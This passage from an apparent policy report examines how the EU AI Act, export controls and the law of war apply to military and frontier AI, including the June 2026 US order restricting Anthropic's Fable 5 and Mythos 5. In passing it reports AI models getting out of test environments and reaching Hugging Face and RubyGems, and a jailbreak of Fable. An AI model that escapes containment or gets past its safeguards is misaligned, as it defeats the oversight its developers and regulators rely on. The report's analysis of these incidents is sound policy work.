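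Vogiatzoglou suspects that building a separate product just to avoid the Act will often be unprofitable, which may limit the problem. This reasoning is plausible for border cameras, but a company can cheaply make a second version of a general-purpose model by changing its safeguards.

### Exclusions outside the EU

Many countries have few binding AI rules from which to exempt their armed forces. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no developer at the frontier. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. Prohibitions covered uses of a system almost four times as often as its capabilities. In most of these places, the company in the grid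 case would have had few duties even if it had never dealt with an army.

South Korea's general AI law, in force since January 2026, excludes AI developed and used solely for defence or national security, but only the kinds that a presidential decree specifies. The government therefore has to publish which kinds it excludes, and outsiders can check that text. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act has no such requirement.

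The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty excludes national defence entirely. States also need not apply it to national security activities, on the understanding that they still respect international law, including human rights. Vogiatzoglou finds even this conditional exemption hard to justify because the older European Convention on Human Rights has no general national security exclusion. A person under surveillance for national security could still bring a case under the Convention, but could not rely on the treaty's more specific duties.

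American states have less choice, because the US Constitution prevents them from regulating the federal government's operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", which it defines to exclude lawful activity by the federal government. A Californian developer would have to consider whether criminals might use its model to attack a power grid, but not whether the US Army might lawfully do so. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, exempted work under Defense Department contracts, except for decisions about jobs and housing.

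### The research exemption and the Commission's inquiries

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act separately exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. This exemption drew little public attention until the test incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. The companies have a serious argument that the exemption protects them. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On this reading, a developer could test a dangerous model for months before owing any duty under the Act.

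The exemption does not cover testing "in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory to gather data. The Commission gives the example of a town that tries facial recognition on volunteers at a carnival. These incidents fit that definition poorly because OpenAI did not intend to test anything on Hugging Face.

The Commission has a better argument if the company was already using the model. It told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly reads the Act as applying once a company deploys a system internally, but not to testing before that. On that reading, the Act would cover a model that already writes code for its developer's engineers, but might not cover one that has never left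 the test environment. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Models that customers could already use had lost the exemption before the test began.

The Commission has also taken a broader position, telling Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers' duties run from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement. This makes sense for a model that eventually goes on sale, but it is harder to reconcile with the definition if the model never does. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus because the Act is product legislation. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that it would need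 updating if the broad reading of the exemption were correct. The Council of Europe's treaty avoids some of this difficulty because its research exemption does not cover tests that could interfere with human rights.

In August, the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. According to a report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure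 to assess risks during internal research. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

The investigations may depend partly on what the companies reported. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI did, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on an earlier incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software packages.

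Experts disagree about what the Commission could do if it found a breach. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) lists restricting access among the AI Office's powers. The Act's wording partly explains the disagreement. The Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine is a strong incentive only for companies with European customers.

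A company could also rely on the research and military exclusions in succession. It could develop and test a model under the first, then supply it only to an army under the second, and perhaps never owe any duty under the Act. If the Commission is right about internal use, using the model for its own work in between might bring the company within the Act. The company in the grid case is clearly covered only because it sells to hospitals. If it sold only to the army, it would probably have fewer duties, even though the foreign country's grid would be no safer.

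## Export controls on AI models

Export control law covers military AI, because much of its purpose is to keep military capabilities from other countries. Even a company that sells a model only to its own country's army may need a licence before it can provide the model to any foreigner. In June 2026 the US government used this power on two models that Anthropic had released days earlier, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer within hours. The government withdrew the order eighteen days later, and no court is reported to have ruled on whether it was lawful.

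### Items, exports, users and licences

The main American rules on dual-use exports are the Export Administration Regulations. Their legal basis is a 2018 law, the Export Control Reform Act, and an agency of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), administers them. The regulations cover goods, software and technology. "Technology" here means information, such as the drawings for an aircraft engine, needed to develop, produce or use another item.

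An exporter first checks a control list to see which destinations need a licence for the item. A precise five-axis milling machine can normally go to Germany without one, but not to China. The exporter then works out whether the planned deal is an export. Shipping the machine abroad is one, and so is emailing its design files to a customer overseas. Moving the machine from Germany to a third country is a "reexport", and passing it to a new user within Germany is an "in-country transfer".

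A company can also export technology without sending anything abroad. If an engineer in Ohio shows controlled designs to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to China. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains that these "deemed exports" are why nationality mattered so much in the Anthropic case.

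Whether an export needs a licence also depends on who will use it and for what. A laptop that isn't on any list may still need a licence if the seller knows that a foreign missile programme will use it. A company that needs a licence applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application.

BIS can also bypass the list by sending one company an is-informed letter, a private notice that the company needs a licence for specified items or dealings. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often before it publishes a broader rule. Nvidia received one in August 2022 about its A100 and H100 chips, and public restrictions followed that October.

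The State Department runs a separate list for weapons, the US Munitions List. It covers items such as tanks and guided missiles, and exporters need a licence for almost every destination. A general-purpose model fits this list badly, since most items are listed because they were designed for military use. A version trained specifically to attack power grids would fit better.

Many countries have similar control lists because 42 states, including the United States, Japan and Russia, agree on shared lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996. China is not a member. The arrangement is not a treaty. Each member makes its own licensing decisions, and any member can block a change to the lists. In 2013 the members added software specially designed to create, control or deliver "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences. Security researchers protested that they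 needed to exchange such material to fix flaws, and the members later added exceptions. The 2013 entry is probably the closest existing one to a model that can hack, but general-purpose models are not specially designed for hacking.

The company in the grid case could sell its model to hospitals and the army in its own country without exporting anything, as long as no foreign employee had access to the weights. It would probably need a licence to sell the model to an ally's army if the model were on an export control list. But export controls would not stop its own country's army from using the model against the foreign grid.

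### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 and gave a limited group access to the related Mythos 5 the same day. According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable before its release. A researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found what officials took to be a jailbreak (a way past the model's safeguards). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the government. An official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

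In a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order took effect at once and also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company blocked everyone's access because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

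Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described it as making a cyber weapon operable and accused the company of putting its product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

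The government may have had a second reason. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this. If the report is true, this fear is a better reason for an export control than the jailbreak, which is as useful to American criminals as to foreign ones.

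The government eased the controls, then lifted them. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. An annex named the partners, and the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not address Fable. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available again the next day.

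Little is public about what Anthropic gave in return. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed to security commitments. In his second letter, Lutnick mentioned a promise to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A rival could learn little from this about how to avoid a similar order.

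### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied partly on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The section lists informing a person that a licence is required as one form of interim control, so the government can use a letter. What it must do before sending one is less clear. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had completed the interagency and public notice process that they said the law required.

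Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. He reasoned that is-informed letters, unlike licences, do not need sign-off from other departments (S&P Global, 2026). That describes BIS's usual practice, but it does not settle whether section 4817 has its own procedure that the department skipped.

The other ground, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, avoids this problem. It lets BIS tell a person that they need a licence to export any item covered by the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the models' reported hacking abilities give BIS a factual basis for finding such a risk. But the section applies only to exports of covered items, and critics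 doubted that access to Fable was an export or a covered item.

### Is a model "technology"?

Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Mayer Brown points out that technology has to be information needed to make or use another item, and that Lutnick did not name that item. The regulations list "models" among their examples of technology, but that wording dates from at least 1996 and has nothing to do with AI.

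Rozenshtein thinks the weights are the easiest part of a model to control, since they are the technology itself. But ordinary customers never receive them, so a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might need in order to fix the jailbreak.

The controlled export could also be the model's answers. Working instructions for breaking into a control system could count as information needed to use controlled hacking tools, and the customer clearly receives them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the two models and did not mention particular answers. The answers also did not exist when Lutnick sent the letter, and BIS has said that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release.

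The government could instead classify a model as software, which the regulations also cover. But the controls might then not apply to sharing the model with foreigners inside the United States, because the deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A file of weights is arguably closer to object code, since computers can run it but people cannot read it.

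### Is remote access an export?

In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that letting someone use software over a network is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, companies relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. By the reasoning in these opinions, a customer's use of Fable would not be an export.

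The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. A laboratory that collects enough answers can reproduce some of the stronger model's abilities without having its weights, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing a model's answers to object code. Engineers can, with much effort, work out a program's source code from its object code, yet BIS does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

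This comparison works well for a Canadian lawyer in Boston who uses Fable to check contracts, but less well for a laboratory that sends millions of queries solely to copy the model. BIS could more easily have defended a rule against bulk querying than one that treated the lawyer and the laboratory alike.

Critics also pointed to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. Rozenshtein writes that the House felt the bill was necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. The Senate sponsors say that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, because legislators often write bills to remove doubt about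 a power that an agency may already have, and American courts are wary of drawing conclusions from bills that have not become law.

### Can a rule about military intelligence cover every foreigner?

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence users in a short list of countries. Lutnick applied it to all foreign nationals, both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign researchers in San Francisco. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on this basis "without precedent".

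The government could argue that a narrower order would have failed. The section covers the risk that an item will be diverted to a military intelligence service. A Chinese officer could open an account through a Norwegian front company or use a foreign internet address, so blocking only users in China would barely slow the officer down. But the officer could also use an American front company, which the order did not restrict. Citizenship is also a poor indicator of whether someone works for a foreign intelligence service, and Lutnick did not explain in his letter what military intelligence use the models made possible.

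### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued the US government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, DC. It had built its platform on Fable and had employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes the company's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use the model. Legion asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

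The case was difficult from the start because the 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge a federal agency. A plaintiff therefore usually has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Then, a week after Legion sued, the government withdrew the order. Courts generally dismiss a case when there is nothing left to cancel, though they make exceptions for short-lived measures that the government is likely to repeat against the same plaintiff. No ruling in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* had been reported by early December 2026.

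Without a ruling, the government can rely on the same two grounds again, and cloud companies remain unsure how far export controls cover their services. Mayer Brown warns that a broad reading could affect any company that offers foreigners a cloud tool for finding software flaws.

### Controls on weights, access and chips

The United States had tried a more conventional approach eighteen months earlier. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips worldwide. It also added the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to the control list as entry 4E091. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* gives 15 May 2025 as the general compliance date. The rule would have required a licence to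 send a copy of these weights abroad, but it did not treat a foreigner's use of a model hosted in the United States as an export.

Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule's text stayed in the regulations, although many accounts treat the announcement as the end of the rule. BIS removed most of the text, including the entry for model weights, only on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The entry was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but the government had said it would not enforce it.

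The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, summarises it as covering a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if this poses a serious national security risk. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. Mayer Brown still described it as pending at the end of June. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Even if the bill becomes law, someone will still have to decide which models to control.

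BIS found a way to restrict remote use of chips without new legislation. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia already needed a licence to receive advanced chips, which BIS confirmed in guidance described in Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But the subsidiary could rent time on the same chips in someone else's data centre. The rule of 19 November 2026 makes this harder by regulating the shipment of the chips instead of the rental. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

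The new rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

That is a small fraction of what training a frontier model takes. Linked data centres count together, which stops an operator from splitting a Chinese customer's work among several smaller sites. A data centre that was already serving such customers at this scale has 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's lawyers consider some of BIS's claims about these existing arrangements contestable.

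BIS cannot easily use the same method for models. It can attach a condition on remote use when American chips are shipped to a data centre in Malaysia. Anthropic can serve a customer there without shipping anything, so BIS has no physical export to attach such a condition to. The chip rule may keep a foreign laboratory from training a rival to Fable, but it does not restrict who uses Fable.

American policy on chips has also changed direction. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would no longer presume that it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and would instead consider them case by case.

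### Why published weights escape

Export controls generally do not cover information and software that anyone can already get. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this exception is in section 734.7 of the regulations and stems from the constitutional protection of free speech. Publishing a model's weights on the internet therefore takes them out of the regulations' scope, with narrow exceptions such as strong encryption software. The AI Diffusion Rule also did not cover open-weight models, so a company could have avoided the rule by publishing its model's weights. Reddie gives the practical reason for leaving these models out, which is that nobody can contain the distribution of weights after their release.

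A law banning publication in advance would close that gap for American developers, but it would have to survive a First Amendment challenge and would not bind foreign developers. BIS had no American developer to send a letter to when China's Moonshot AI launched its open-weight model Kimi K3, just over two weeks after Commerce lifted the order on Anthropic.

Hoefer distinguishes two approaches to control by how they treat existing alternatives. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government considers what a model adds to what an adversary can already get, and does not restrict the model if it adds very little. Under a capability-based approach, a sensitive ability is enough to justify control. The second approach is easier to administer because officials need to test only the model itself, not the alternatives. It also lets them act before an ability has spread, which is important because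 nobody can reverse an export of this kind. But almost every frontier model has some sensitive ability, so the government would have to restrict nearly all of them or choose among them on grounds it had not published. This became a practical problem in June, when Anthropic argued that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws but Commerce did not put GPT-5.5 under similar controls.

Export controls can also help alternatives to the controlled product improve. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of American export controls, lists night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption among earlier cases in which strict controls encouraged buyers to look elsewhere. He does not conclude that the government should give up controls, since sales without them would also reach China and Russia. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) go further and argue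 that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. That is probably right over several years, but over six months a control might still give hospitals and power companies time to repair their networks, if they can still use the model.

### Citizenship checks and allied defenders

The June order left them unable to use it. An internet address suggests where a customer is but not the customer's nationality, and a business account may have thousands of users of many nationalities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. A bank could adapt its existing identity checks, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would have to collect passport details even from people who want help with homework, and protect those records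 from theft.

Woodward and Rogoyski observe that allied governments and companies lost the models without warning or contractual remedy. Axios reported that the loss had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. The partial exemption of 26 June did not obviously help them, since Anthropic described the first organisations to regain Mythos as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. A British water company that had been using Fable to search for flaws in its own software had to wait until July to regain access, while criminals could still use open-weight models.

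Some Europeans read the episode as proof that Washington could switch off their AI at will. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that this was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. The facts support this argument, because American customers also lost access and the trigger seems to have been a report about security. But an ally planning its defences has to consider what the US government can do as well as what it intended this time.

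Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on domestic computers and keep open-weight models in reserve. Few of these countries could build a frontier model themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power behind such systems. The reserve is also less secure than it looks, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and an ally that relied on one would replace its dependence on the United States with some dependence on China.

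### Was it the only tool fast enough?

Sacks presented the order as a last resort, and the case for this is fairly good. No American statute let an official halt the release of a dangerous model. The executive order of 2 June offered only a voluntary process, and Anthropic had already refused a request to pause. A new regulation would normally take months, whereas the letter worked the same evening. Economic sanctions were no better suited. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the Treasury has used them to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but that the sanctions statute protects informational materials and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

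When speed matters, the government can justifiably stop access before explaining why, but it should still explain afterwards. Lutnick could have set out the evidence for Anthropic in confidence, given the order an expiry date and listed what the company had to fix. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence. The public learned the letter's wording four days later because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" available to the administration, and notes that the order also took the models away from people who were using them for defence.

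The order was also an odd remedy for a jailbreak. It let Anthropic keep serving Americans, so a company that could verify nationality could have left the flaw in place and kept selling to American criminals. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which customers were American, so if the danger was the jailbreak, Commerce got the result it wanted partly by accident.

Commerce could make its approach more predictable. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish technical criteria and use 0Y521, a temporary control-list category for items not yet classified, so that developers know before a release whether they need a licence. Kessler seemed to prefer keeping the threat of an order, telling the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. That threat can work even if a court would eventually reject the order,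 because few companies can afford to keep their best product offline while they wait for the judgment. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters.

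## The law of war and the review of weapons

The law of war restricts what the army in the grid case may do with its model, which export controls do not. This law, also called international humanitarian law, consists of treaties and customary rules that limit how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. It applies to both sides, whoever started the war. The most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and has been joined by more than 170 states. Many of the same rules are also customary law, so they bind states that have not joined the protocol, including the United States, Israel, India and Turkey.

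Most of these rules start to apply when fighting starts. An important exception is the duty to review new weapons, which applies in peacetime and is the closest thing in the law of war to a product safety check.

### Weapons, means and methods of warfare

The Protocol uses the terms "weapon", "means of warfare" and "method of warfare" without defining them. Lawyers generally call an object a weapon if someone designs or uses it to injure people or damage property. "Means of warfare" is a wider term that also covers the equipment a force uses to attack, such as a missile's launcher and guidance radar. A method of warfare is a way of fighting. Refusing to take prisoners is an unlawful method, even for soldiers who use only lawful weapons such as rifles.

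Software has no physical features that mark it as a weapon, so its classification depends on its use or purpose. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an unofficial study of cyber operations, counts a cyber tool as a weapon if it is used, designed or intended to be used to cause injury or damage. A program that wrecks a turbine is therefore a weapon, unlike one that copies the turbine's blueprints.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

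Distinction means a force may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. An ammunition depot normally qualifies, and a school qualifies only if troops are using it. A rocket too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city is unlawful in itself, because nobody can aim it at a military objective.

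Under the rule of proportionality, a commander may not attack even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for this comparison. Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available before the attack.

The duty of precaution requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit.

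A power grid can be a military objective if it supplies radar stations or arms factories, but it usually supplies hospitals and water pumps as well. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity system, alleging both attacks on civilian objects and excessive civilian harm. An army using the model in the grid case would have to find out which substations feed the radar and, if possible, cut off only those. Software might be better than missiles for this, because engineers can switch an undamaged substation back on.

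Lawyers disagree about whether switching off a substation is an "attack". The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence, and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports that its experts could not agree on whether this includes operations that stop equipment from working without physically damaging it. The answer determines whether most of the rules above apply. A blackout long enough to kill hospital patients would probably count as an attack under any interpretation, but a two-hour blackout might not.

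### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of the Protocol requires any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans lasers designed to blind. They also check whether the weapon would cause needless suffering, and whether troops could aim it and limit its effects in the expected combat conditions.

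The duty to review weapons falls on the state, not the manufacturer. A state that buys a missile abroad must do its own review, even if the seller's government has already done one. The United States has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, before the Protocol existed.

A review should begin while a weapon is still being designed, when changes are cheap. Much of the work happens when an army buys the weapon. A notice on the meetings page of UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, describes procurement as the phase in which officials conduct legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact.

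Unlike nuclear safeguards, the weapons review has no enforcer and almost no means of detecting a breach. States do not have to publish a review or even say they have done one, and no outside inspector checks. Few have publicly described a standing review procedure. A government that skips a review, or tells its lawyers what to conclude, is unlikely to face consequences unless the weapon later causes an obvious violation.

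### Which AI systems need a review?

An autonomous drone that carries explosives needs a weapons review. The reviewers have to examine its targeting software as well as the airframe and warhead, because the software determines whether the drone can distinguish a tank from a tractor.

Cyber tools need a review if the army plans to damage or disable something with them. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies the duty to review weapons to cyber means of warfare, and a 2011 US Air Force instruction required legal reviews of cyber capabilities as well as weapons. The same way into a network may serve both spying and sabotage, so an army that acquires a tool for spying should review it again before using it for sabotage.

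Whether a targeting aid needs review is more disputed. If commanders rely on the software to decide what is a military objective, it is part of how they attack, and there is a good case for reviewing it as a means or method of warfare. Maven, which had Anthropic's Claude running inside it during the Iran campaign, injures nobody by itself, so a government could compare it to a map. Unlike a map, however, it produces targets by the thousand each day for officers to strike. The review would have to consider the software's error rate and how much time officers have to check each target.

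A general-purpose model needs no review when its developer releases it to the public, because the developer is not a state. It also needs no review if an army uses it only to draft letters. The duty begins when the army studies or acquires the model for use in attacks, because the duty depends on the planned use rather than on what the model can do.

In the grid case, nobody has to review the hospitals' version. If the company's country has joined the Protocol, the army should have started reviewing its own version around the time of the supervised trials. The model could well pass, perhaps with conditions on its use, because it is not indiscriminate by nature if operators can limit which parts of the grid they switch off. The reviewers would not ask whether a private company ought to have such a model, or how well the company guards the weights.

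### Why a single review is not enough

An AI system's behavior can change in a week, whereas an artillery shell behaves in much the same way for decades. The developer may retrain the model or adjust its safeguards, and the army may connect it to new sensors or send it to a country where farm vehicles look different from those in its training data. If the army uses the model by remote access, the supplier can replace it without the army noticing, unless the contract forbids this.

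Small changes can matter at the pace of modern targeting. Suppose a system proposes 340 targets a day, the average rate of strikes in the Iran campaign, and wrongly labels a civilian object as military in 0.5% of cases. It would make 1.7 such errors a day (340 × 0.005). If an update raised the error rate to 2%, it would make 6.8 a day.

Testing for such a change takes many trials. If reviewers see no errors in *n* independent tests, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To establish that it is below 0.5%, they need about 600 tests without an error (3 ÷ 0.005). They would need to run the tests under conditions that resemble combat and repeat them after every update that might affect the result.

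Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* notes that a UN expert group has called for legal compliance throughout a weapon's life cycle. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants at a January 2026 consultation wanted a draft text to require new training and technical support whenever an AI system changes. A few objected that the draft recommended legal reviews and testing rather than requiring them.

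A workable approach is for reviewers to approve a specific version of an AI system for specific tasks and places, and to list in advance the changes that require a new review. The army would also need the right to keep using the approved version until reviewers cleared its replacement.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The US military has rules of this kind in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

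Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them. The directive exempts some types, including systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles under human supervision. The deputy secretary can waive the approvals when the military need is urgent. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the department must test it again, and a substantial change to the algorithms or intended targets can require new approval.

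The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, so it would not cover a model that attacks power grids, no matter how independently the model worked. It is also an internal policy, so the department can rewrite it and a civilian harmed by a drone cannot sue to enforce it.

The Pentagon is rewriting the directive. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Tan, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*). The deadline passed, and by late September the government had not published a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest one available to the public. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan,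 2026), a commentary in Just Security, favours updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Congress could turn parts of the directive into law through the annual defence authorisation act. So far it has mainly asked for information. The 2024 act requires the department to tell the defence committees when it changes the directive, and the 2025 act requires reports on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys. Congress had not completed the 2027 act by the start of December 2026.

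### Oversight staff and a new drone command

The Pentagon needs staff to apply rules like these. On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI. Oliverio (2026) writes in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts for this work as of February. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the GAO they had been busy with other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI.

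The GAO recommended that the department address the staff shortage and give the council a formal charter. Lawyers in the armed services conduct the weapons reviews, so the GAO's findings do not show that those reviews are failing. But the lawyers depend on test results and technical advice, which are harder to get from an office where most positions are vacant.

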